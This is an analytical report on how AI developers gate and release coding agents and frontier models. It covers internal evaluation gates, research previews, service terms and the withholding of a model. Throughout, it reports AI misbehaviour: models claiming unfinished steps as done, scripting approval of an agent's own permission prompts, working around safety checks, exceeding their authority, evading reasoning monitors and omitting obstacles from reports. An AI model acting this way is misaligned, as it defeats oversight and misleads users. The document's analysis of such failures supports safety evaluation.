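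The replay results are weak evidence for restarting. OpenAI gives no numbers, and it built the safeguards in response to incidents like the ones it replayed, so we can learn little from the results about new kinds of failure. The model also doesn't behave the same way each time, so a replay without failures can be luck. Limiting the restart to monitored internal use was a sensible response to that uncertainty. OpenAI said in July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since the restart, though it could only count evasions its monitoring caught.

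### Gates before staff get access

By September, OpenAI required some models to complete an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models, along with monitoring of full sessions. The overview doesn't specify what result would keep a model back. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the evaluation comes this early because a model with Astra's hacking ability could cause harm by acting without authorisation during development as well as after release.

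In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, which includes coding agents.

Anthropic previously let staff use a new model as soon as it judged the model ready from tests run during training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a new 24-hour window before wider internal use, in which only a small group had access and the model was kept out of internal agents such as Claude Code. Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real internal coding requests, checked whether the model could evade safeguards and tried to make it steal its own weights, the trained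 numbers that make up the model. Research leadership reviewed the findings and lifted the restrictions, and staff got access on 24 February 2026.

The assessment found no sign of consistent harmful goals, and the model refused to steal weights or cryptographic keys, but it sometimes claimed to have completed steps when it had not. Anthropic says the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. It says the assessment missed this behaviour because the short testing window favoured finding obvious failures, very long sessions were hard to simulate, and the small group of testers couldn't match the variety of real work.

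A short check would probably have missed rare behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses. At exactly that rate, a check of 2,000 responses would have about an 18% chance of including an attempt, while 100,000 responses would almost certainly include several. In one session, an early version started a second agent and wrote a script that pressed the key to approve that agent's permission requests. Both early and final versions occasionally put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, and Anthropic added technical barriers after finding this.

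Anthropic still considers the gate worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the real agent software. The company still needs staff to use the model to find failures that the gate misses, which is a reason to widen internal access gradually. The problem has continued in later models. In September, Anthropic reported rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

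Before an outside launch, Google DeepMind (2025) requires models that reach certain capability levels to pass a review of their safety case, a detailed argument that the risks are manageable. In September 2025 it said it was extending these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced machine-learning research abilities. A coding agent below that level would not need a review under this rule, even if thousands of employees used it. Google updated its safety framework in April 2026, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that it still relies on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

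## Research previews and staged access

A company can learn from its own staff whether an agent is worth using for people like them. To find out how it works for anyone else, the company has to let outsiders use it while it may still have serious faults. AI companies often do this through a research preview, a release to outside users that the developer labels as unfinished and learns from.

The label concerns how finished the product is, and access concerns who may use it. Companies set the two separately. OpenAI opened Codex as a research preview to several classes of paying customer at once. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview a "gated research preview" and admitted only organisations it had chosen. A private test is open only to invited users, and general availability comes with a promise of support. Two other stages are easier to confuse with a research preview:

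- In a beta, the company has mostly settled what it is building and expects fewer large changes.
- Vetted access limits use to people whose identity or purpose the company has checked. The usual reason is that the product could do harm in the wrong hands, so even a finished product can stay at this stage indefinitely.

A beta can involve higher stakes than a preview. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a beta that lets users link their bank, credit card and investment accounts to Claude. Two weeks earlier, it had opened a research preview called Claude Duet to some paying subscribers. These labels indicate how finished Anthropic considers each feature, but users have to judge for themselves how much damage a fault could do.

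### What companies promise at each stage

OpenAI's *Service Terms* define anything the company offers on an alpha, preview, early access or beta basis as a "Beta Service". OpenAI provides these "as-is" and does not indemnify customers against legal claims that others bring over the product. The *Provision record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, quotes a further clause in which OpenAI accepts no liability for Beta Services. ConductAtlas has found similar clauses on 281 platforms, so AI companies are not unusual in using them.

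OpenAI has changed its terms for Beta Services over time. A post in the developer forum thread *OpenAI Your Systems Are Failing, Nothing Is Working! Please Respond* quotes an earlier version in which OpenAI gave no assurance that a Beta Service would ever become generally available or that customers' content would not be lost. Another old copy of the terms let OpenAI use content from Beta Services to improve its products. The corresponding sentence in the current terms omits that permission, although other clauses may still govern how OpenAI uses customers' data.

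| Stage | What the company promises | Limits and data |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted early access for safety researchers (OpenAI, December 2024) | Nothing lasting; OpenAI may change or cancel it | Safety research only; OpenAI may review prompts and answers to enforce the terms |
| Preview or beta (OpenAI) | The product "as-is", without indemnification | Varies by product |
| Research preview (Anthropic) | An early look at something likely to change significantly | Varies by feature |
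| General availability (Anthropic's developer platform) | A stable, fully supported feature, with a timeline and a migration path before removal | Standard terms |
| Vetted access to Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, late 2026) | A finished model for approved organisations | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring |

The early access row comes from OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), and the general availability row comes from Anthropic's developer documentation. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains the 30-day rule, from which some security customers are exempt for now.

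Under these terms, customers bear most of the losses from a failure. A company that uses a beta for a pilot, as OpenAI's guide allows, has no more protection under the Beta Services clause than someone trying an alpha. A customer's faulty code can also harm people who never accepted the terms.

### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic released Claude Code as a "limited research preview" on 24 February 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). In its announcement, also titled *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic said it wanted to learn how developers use Claude for coding so that it could improve future models. The company called the tool an early product and planned to improve the reliability of tool calls, support for long-running commands, the display, and the model's understanding of its own abilities.

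Claude Code became generally available 87 days later, on 22 May, as Willison noted live from the launch event. Anthropic's stated reason, in *Introducing Claude 4*, was "extensive positive feedback". Anthropic did not say how many people had taken part, what they had complained about or whether it had fixed the four weaknesses. On the same day it launched beta extensions for two popular code editors, so customers of the generally available product could still be using unfinished parts.

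OpenAI's Codex preview opened on 16 May 2025 to customers on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. OpenAI told them that they could not yet give the agent images or correct it while it worked, and that they should check all its code before using it. The agent ran in an isolated container without internet access, which limited what a mistake could damage.

On 3 June, OpenAI opened the preview to Plus subscribers and also let users give the agent internet access during a task. If accidents had become more common, the company would have had to compare tasks with and without internet access to tell whether the new users or the new permission was responsible. Making the changes one at a time would have made the preview easier to learn from but slower.

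Codex left preview on 6 October, after 143 days. Besides the adoption figures for its own engineers, OpenAI reported that daily use had grown more than tenfold since early August and that GPT-5-Codex had processed over 40 trillion tokens (the units of text that models read and write) in three weeks. It described Codex as more reliable than before but gave no failure rate. It said general availability "reflects how quickly developers and teams everywhere are adopting it". The release also included tools that let administrators monitor the agent and enforce safer settings, which a large customer would reasonably want before relying on it. The change was also commercial, because cloud tasks would count towards customers' usage limits from 20 October.

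### Previews of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos

Claude Code and Codex were unfinished when they were released as previews. By 2026, companies were also using previews for models that worked well but whose safeguards were in doubt.

At the US government's request, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller related models on 26 June 2026 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) warns these partners that safeguards against hacking and biological misuse may block or delay legitimate work. OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether the safeguards held back misuse and whether ordinary users could still get their work done.

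General availability followed 13 days later, on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes work with partners to find weaknesses and strengthen the safeguards, but does not report how often the safeguards blocked legitimate requests during the preview. It reports that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier models' safeguards did, which could mean better detection, more false alarms or both. Users whose requests are blocked can retry them on a less capable model.

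OpenAI also cites about 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, used to search automatically for ways past the safeguards. On the first day of the preview it had already reported over 700,000 hours, so little or none of that testing can have depended on what partners found. In IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the White House had signalled it was comfortable with a wider release once testing was complete. A White House official said companies do not need permission for such a release.

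Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a restricted group in early April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but committed up to $100 million in credits towards the partners' use.

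Partners were meant to use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and announces that about 150 more organisations would join. Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview itself to everyone. In an April statement that Willison quoted, it proposed to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, and later to release models as capable as Mythos Preview with those safeguards. Willison, who was not among the partners, thought the delay was reasonable because it gave defenders extra time.

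On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not built safeguards robust enough for general release and knew of no other developer that had. One week later it released Fable 5, which a spokesperson told Semafor differs from Mythos only in what the safeguards allow. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from restricting the model to releasing a public version. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in that week, or it may have settled for less precise ones, since it had said the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. Fable 5 hands questions about hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8, and doing this is easier than telling attackers from defenders.

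Mythos Preview could not provide much evidence that Fable 5's safeguards work, because the partners were using a version without them. Anthropic instead asked hackers to get past the safeguards. The company says none succeeded, but Semafor's report doesn't give the number of hackers or attempts.

Anthropic has kept this division. In September, it released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to participants in Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are likewise the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.2 gives vetted organisations access to more of its abilities. Vetted access began as a temporary preview for selected partners and has become a lasting arrangement.

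| Release | Preview period | Who had access | Company's stated basis for wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 February to 22 May 2025 (87 days) | Developers, in a "limited" preview | Positive feedback |
| Codex | 16 May to 6 October 2025 (143 days) | Pro, Business and Enterprise customers; Plus from 3 June | Rapid adoption |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July 2026 (13 days) | A small group of partners known to the US government | Completed testing and stronger safeguards |
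| Claude Mythos Preview | From April 2026 | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | New safeguards, in the separate public model Fable 5 |

All three previews that ended in general availability were shorter than six months, the average Google Cloud gives for its own previews.

### Deciding when a preview is over

Neither company said at the start of these previews what results would end or extend them. OpenAI announced on the first day of the GPT-5.6 preview that it expected general availability within weeks. Anthropic came closest to giving a criterion when it wrote that general access to Mythos-level abilities required "highly robust safeguards", but it did not say how robust they had to be or how it would measure this.

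Adoption and positive feedback, the reasons given for releasing Claude Code and Codex, are evidence that an agent is worth using. They are much weaker evidence of how often it fails, and almost no evidence of how often it fails severely when such failures are rare. If one Codex task in 10,000 had deleted something important, daily use could still have grown tenfold. Disappointed users also tend to leave, so feedback from those who remain is biased in the tool's favour.

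A company has reasons to avoid a fixed criterion for ending a preview. The preview may reveal an unexpected fault, and the product could then meet the criterion without being ready for release. Competitors might also use a published failure rate in their advertising. But a company can set a minimum in advance and still delay release for other reasons. For Codex, OpenAI could have said that it would end the preview only after its monitoring had checked 30,000 tasks in a row without finding a severe unauthorised action. If the monitoring caught every such action, that result would have supported a claim, with 95% confidence, that they occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks.

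### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI describes its approach as iterative deployment, which means starting conservatively and improving based on what it learns from real use. The argument for this approach assumes that some faults appear only in real use, that a limited release keeps their early harm small, that the company will learn from them and act, and that it can withdraw the release if something goes badly wrong. If all of this is true, releasing in stages is safer than releasing to everyone at once, and the company learns more than it would by waiting. But if part of it is false, a preview may expose people to harm without much benefit.

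OpenAI adds that waiting also does harm, because restrictions on GPT-5.6 keep useful tools from people who defend computer systems, while attackers can turn to other models. Vetted access addresses much of this concern, because a company can give defenders access without opening the model to everyone.

### Faults that appear only in real use

Testing can miss some faults. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview missed the behaviour that later concerned the company most, and staff found it through ordinary work. Outside users add more variety, including old codebases, unusual settings and unclear requests.

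Larger previews can reveal rarer faults. The number of independent sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once is roughly three divided by the failure rate. A fault that occurs in one session in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 sessions (1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95).

Engineers may dismiss a single strange report as a fluke, and a 95% chance of seeing at least three takes about 63,000 sessions. The table also shows how many sessions a day a preview as short as GPT-5.6's would need.

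| How often the fault occurs | Sessions for a 95% chance of one occurrence | Sessions for a 95% chance of three | Sessions a day to see it once in a 13-day preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,300 | 230 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63,000 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 1,260,000 | 46,000 |

A preview with 100 partners would need about 23 sessions a day from each to have a good chance of revealing the 1-in-10,000 fault within 13 days. OpenAI has not published the number of partners or sessions, so outsiders can't tell which faults the GPT-5.6 preview could have found. The last row is for the rarest fault that OpenAI expects to measure by replaying past ChatGPT sessions. A small preview is therefore unlikely to catch faults too rare for the replays. It is more useful for finding faults that the replays can't reproduce, such as those that develop over a long exchange with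 a user.

Users may not notice a fault. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 sessions and users recognise and report only one occurrence in ten, the preview needs about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of at least one report. Silent failures may produce no reports until long after the preview has ended.

Critics call research previews unpaid testing, since customers spend time finding a company's mistakes and often pay a subscription as well. Companies can answer that participants choose to join, get early access and sometimes pay less. OpenAI offered Codex at no extra cost for the first weeks, and Anthropic gave credits to its Mythos partners. The exchange is fair if users know what is still uncertain and can check the results, but less fair if the company could have found the fault by paying testers. A company that suspects a weakness should look for it before the preview.

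### Keeping early harm small

Suppose again that a fault occurs in one session in 10,000. If the company stopped a preview after 30,000 sessions to repair the fault, it would have occurred about three times on average. If the same product went straight to the public and ran a million sessions a day, the fault would occur about 3,000 times in a month. Limiting the number of users can prevent nearly all the harm from a fault, provided the company finds and repairs it before letting in more people.

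The calculation counts failures but does not account for their severity, and a single failure can be very serious. A coding agent that publishes a customer database does the same damage whether it has 100 users or a million. Limiting the agent's access is a better defence against such failures than limiting the number of users. When the Codex preview launched, several classes of paying customer could use it, but the agent had no internet access. That restriction probably did more to contain severe accidents than releasing a less restricted agent to fewer users would have.

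Faulty code from a research preview can put participants' customers at risk, as well as the participants themselves. A company can restrict previews to test environments, as Google Cloud advises its customers to do, but then it learns less about how the model performs in real work. For an agent with access to live systems, the safer compromise is to require approval for actions that could affect outsiders.

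Restricting access to a few organisations creates different risks. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Kelsey Piper points out that the Mythos programme left a private company holding ways to attack almost every well-known software project. Platformer adds that the model's weights became a more valuable target for thieves. These objections are weaker against a short restriction than an indefinite one, because a wide release without safeguards would have given the same attacks to anyone.

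### Whether the company will act

A preview helps only if the company is willing to delay or change the product because of what it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic both have strong reasons to go ahead with a release, and a preview is harder to prolong when competitors and investors are watching it. A Reuters report on Fable 5, carried by The Standard, notes that the two companies were racing to go public and that a wider release could help Anthropic extend its lead in valuation.

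OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 supports some of this worry. OpenAI released the model 13 days after the preview began, even though it was more likely to overstep users' instructions, because the company considered such behavior rare enough to accept. OpenAI had also announced that it planned to release the model within weeks before any partner could report a problem, so the preview was more likely to lead to changes in the safeguards than to stop the release.

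Companies can reply that they also lose money by releasing a bad product, because programmers can switch to a rival. This gives them a good reason to fix faults that customers notice, but less reason to fix faults that harm other people or that customers discover years later. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from most customers shows that a company can give up sales for safety, at least for a while.

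Outsiders could more easily judge whether previews change anything if companies published even a short list of the faults they found, the changes they made and the problems still open. Anthropic did part of this when it named four weaknesses in Claude Code at the start of the preview.

### Taking a release back

A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone, as OpenAI did with its original Codex model in 2023. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for nearly three weeks under a US government order. Developers that publish a model's weights can't withdraw the model, because anyone can keep a copy. Iterative deployment is therefore much easier to defend for products like Codex and Claude Code than for models that people can download.

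Withdrawing a coding agent does not undo its work. Code it wrote stays in customers' products, and stolen passwords remain compromised. OpenAI tests whether its models avoid overwriting users' changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 (0.83 against 0.88). If an agent overwrites a day's unsaved work, returning to the older model won't restore it. Backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of code, reverse more of this damage than withdrawing the model does.

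Work habits built around a preview are also hard to undo, even for a team that knew from the start that the product might be withdrawn. At the launch of the Codex preview, OpenAI said that its own teams were already building new routines around the tool, such as planning tasks for it at the start of the day. By October, the grocery company Instacart had connected Codex to its internal system for coding agents. A company's freedom to withdraw a preview is part of the safety argument for previews, but a withdrawal disrupts customers who rely on the product. Early notice and access to an older version reduce the disruption. Anthropic promises a timeline for removing generally available features on its developer platform, while preview users are told only that the product may change.

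### A preview open to every subscriber for a year

A coding agent that is open to every paying subscriber and runs a million sessions a day would take about 43 minutes to collect the 30,000 sessions needed to show the 1-in-10,000 fault. If it had been in research preview for a year, the developer could no longer justify that label by saying that more sessions were needed to find common or even fairly rare faults.

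A developer might keep the "research preview" label because it is still learning about slow effects, such as whether code written by the agent becomes harder to maintain or whether programmers review it less carefully as they come to trust it. A year could be too short to answer those questions. But they would justify the label only if the developer were collecting evidence about them and most subscribers knew what remained uncertain. Frequent large changes to the product would also justify the label, since users who build on it should expect things to break.

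Without either reason, the preview label mainly lowers expectations and, under terms like OpenAI's, leaves customers without indemnification. The product is in practice generally available, and users would be right to judge it by that standard. The Codex preview was open to Plus subscribers and everyone on the higher plans for its last four months, but OpenAI was still adding major features and ended the preview within five months of launch.

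A company can also make a model generally available while it is still experimenting. When OpenAI ended the GPT-5.6 preview, it said it had deliberately made the safeguards strict and would loosen them as it learned from real use. Customers who joined after 9 July were therefore still helping to test the safeguards.

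## Safety limits and the decision to withhold a model

A company can also decide not to release a finished model to outside users. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. OpenAI withheld the model because it took actions that users had not authorised and did not always accurately report what it had done.

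The improvement and the faults may be connected. Suppose an agent fixing the login bug wants to check its fix against the customer database but doesn't have the password. Instead of giving up, a persistent agent may search the machine for a password and use it. Training an agent to work past obstacles can therefore make it more likely to break rules, unless it learns to tell a rule from a technical problem. OpenAI has not said that this happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, but its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did speak of a trade-off. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

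### Capability thresholds and behaviour standards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company must add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical thresholds for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

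Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A model can cross a threshold without misbehaving. An agent that can break into a well-protected browser has crossed one even if it has never attacked anybody. A behaviour standard covers how the model uses its access, in particular whether it stays within what the user allowed and reports its work honestly.

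| | Capability threshold | Behaviour standard |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much harm could the model do? | Does it stay within its authority and report honestly? |
| Example of a problem | It can exploit unknown flaws in a browser without help | It deletes machines that the user never named |
| Usual remedy | Safeguards and vetted access | More training, monitoring or no release |
| Who can trigger the harm | Mostly people who intend it | Any user with an ordinary request |

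Limiting a model to vetted users is a good way to reduce misuse, because most people who want to fix a login bug don't need an agent that can attack a browser. It helps much less with an agent that oversteps its instructions, since that can harm careful, well-meaning customers too.

The two kinds of limit also interact. An agent that ignores a restriction once in 100,000 tasks is more dangerous if it is highly skilled at hacking. OpenAI recognises this in its requirements for models at its Critical cyber level, which include protection against unauthorised actions by the model as well as against malicious users. A behaviour standard strict enough for a weaker model may therefore be too loose for its successor.

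### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had also broken into outside systems during testing that summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both as reasons to strengthen the company's controls.

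By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, it escaped a browser's sandbox when the browser opened a web page, then ran commands on the underlying computer. This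 work matters more than the perfect score because it used real, protected software and the model could not have memorised the answers.

OpenAI released the model two days later with several layers of protection. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of five attempts would succeed 36% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses automated filters, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities.

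Restricting access could not stop the model from exceeding its authority during ordinary work, so OpenAI relied on training and monitoring instead. One new test used auto-review, an automated check that can refuse a command an agent tries to run. Each case began just after a refusal. The agent could stop, look for a safer method, try a similar command again, or exploit a badly configured setting to get around the check. OpenAI counted the last two as failures and reports that Astra never tried to circumvent the check. Whenever the model uses tools for customers, a monitor also reads its reasoning and actions and stops it if it seems to be exceeding its authority.

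The monitor became less dependable with the release of Astra. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes avoid detection when told to sabotage a task. OpenAI responded that these failures came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor on its other tests. That is a reasonable case for releasing Astra in place of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a weaker one for treating the monitor as a second line of defence, which is most useful when the training has failed.

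The safeguards also make the agent less reliable for honest users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may get a chance to review the flagged action, but a task run through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, stops. If the monitor wrongly stopped one step in 1,000, an overnight job of 500 steps through the API would finish without a false alarm only about 61% of the time (0.999^500). The real rate of false alarms isn't public, so a team that relies on long unattended jobs would need to measure it.

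### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its assigned tasks without checking with the user, and NDTV Profit reports that it tried to use outside tools even when this could create safety risks. OpenAI's explanation did not mention the model's hacking ability. A Critical rating would not by itself have ruled out a release, since the company had released a Critical model less than four weeks earlier.

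Cancelling the launch hurt OpenAI commercially. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the cancellation came on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a rival model, Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6.

### GPT-6.2: released with known regressions

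Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are at the Critical level for hacking and the High level for biological and chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model at the High level for AI self-improvement that OpenAI has released outside the company.

OpenAI found that the models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend, but it also reported several regressions. The models resisted jailbreaks less well during development, so OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The system card also has a section titled "Blocker Deception" on the new models' greater tendency to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

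| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Released 3 September 2026, with restrictions | Shelved in late September 2026 | Released 17 November 2026 |
| Hacking level | Critical | Not given in OpenAI's explanation | Critical |
| Staying within authority | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Did not meet OpenAI's standard | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests |
| Honest reporting | Fewer low-severity flags, many of which concern honesty | Worse than GPT-6 Astra | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles |
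| Public evidence | System card | An official's remarks and press reports | System card, with regressions |

### What separated the second decision from the third

One of OpenAI's public reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was that it misreported its work. For example, an agent might be unable to test a change to a payment system because an outside service is down, then report the change as finished without mentioning the missing test. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2, knowing that it failed to mention obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Misreporting alone therefore can't explain why OpenAI withheld one model and released the other, unless it was much more common or more serious in GPT-6.1 Astra.

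The clearest public difference between the models is how well they stay within their authority. GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's standard for this, while the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests, particularly those involving agents. This difference may well have been the deciding factor, and it would be a sensible place to draw the line, because an agent that exceeds its authority may already have done damage, whereas one that hides an obstacle leaves its user misinformed. But the GPT-6.2 models may not have matched GPT-6 Astra on every test, and OpenAI has not given a comparable rate of overstepping for GPT-6.1 Astra.

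OpenAI also had stronger controls by November. In passages quoted by thezvi, it describes wider monitoring for unauthorised actions, better containment during internal training and testing, and tighter access to versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuse less. With better controls, a model that would have been unacceptable in September could be acceptable, although the controls are less useful if the model can evade monitoring more easily.

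Competition may have mattered too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This is only a coincidence of dates, and the cancellation in September shows that OpenAI would accept a delay at an awkward time. Outsiders still can't exclude it, because the public accounts leave out what they would need:

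- GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the tests it failed
- the score that would have been good enough
- whether GPT-6.2 had to meet the same standard on the same tests
- whether GPT-6.2 is GPT-6.1 with more training, as OpenAI's plan for the base model would suggest

OpenAI publishes system cards only for products, so its *Deployment safety* page lists a document on GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series, among its recent updates, but none on GPT-6.1 Astra. As a result, the public learns less about the model that shows where the limit lies than about the models that passed.

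The change log for the GPT-6 Astra system card shows that OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests by 22 September, six days before it confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra would not launch (OpenAI, 2026). It ran GPT-6 Astra on the updated tests and published the results, so readers can compare that model with later ones. Publishing a withheld model's results on the same tests would not reveal how to build it.

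### Overwriting a user's work

One behaviour test for GPT-5.6 shows that a result can depend on what counts as a failure. The test gives an agent a difficult task and changes the user's files while it works, so that a careless agent will overwrite the changes. OpenAI reports how often the agent avoids overwriting them, and how often it both avoids this and completes the task correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on avoidance, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5, but the two tied at 0.44 on the combined measure.

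If the scores are shares of test tasks, they imply the following results.

| Outcome per 100 tasks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Task done correctly, user's changes intact | 44 | 44 |
| Task not done correctly, user's changes intact | 44 | 39 |
| User's changes overwritten | 12 | 17 |

The combined measure counts doing the job badly and destroying somebody's work as the same kind of failure. GPT-5.6 Sol completed as many tasks safely as GPT-5.5 did, but five more of its attempts ended in lost work instead of harmless failure, a rise of about 40% in overwriting. OpenAI presents the tie as reassuring, which it is for a customer who wants to know how much safe work the agent will produce. Avoidance is the relevant score for deciding whether the agent is safe enough.

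The test creates conflicts on purpose, so an agent would overwrite a user's changes far less often in normal use. OpenAI had relied on extra instructions urging caution to prevent overwriting in earlier models, and trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. It does not say whether GPT-5.5 had these instructions when it scored 0.88. If it did, part of the drop came from removing them from the harness, and a customer who wants more caution could perhaps put similar instructions back.

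The smaller GPT-5.6 models did worse, with avoidance scores of 0.81 for Terra and 0.73 for Luna. A customer who switches to a cheaper model may therefore lose more work as well as see more tasks fail.

### "No worse than the last model"

A company can compare a new model's severe failures with the previous model's or with a fixed limit. Comparing the two models is attractive because it doesn't require agreement on how much harm is acceptable. If people already use the old model and the new one does less damage in the same work, switching to the new one makes them safer.

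Small losses can compound when each release is compared only with the one before it. Suppose a company lets the rate of severe failures rise by up to 10% with each release, which may look like noise each time. After eight releases, the rate can be 1.1^8, or 2.14, times the original. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, with at least six releases of its main models in between, so eight releases could pass in well under two years.

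A series of scores in the GPT-5.6 system card shows how this could happen without anyone deciding to allow it. The scores come from difficult prompts meant to elicit gore.

| Model | Share of safe answers | Safe answers, if the test has 65 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.877 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.831 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.800 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.708 | 46 |

The scores are all consistent with a test of 65 prompts, although OpenAI doesn't state the number. With so few prompts, no change from one model to the next is clearly larger than chance would produce, but the overall fall from 57 to 46 probably is. A reviewer who compared each model only with the one before it could therefore approve every model. Starting from GPT-5.2, the best of the series, does exaggerate the decline, since GPT-5.1 scored 0.800. Gore is also not what worries users of a coding agent, though OpenAI did name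 it as the one exception to its finding that GPT-5.6 performed like earlier models.

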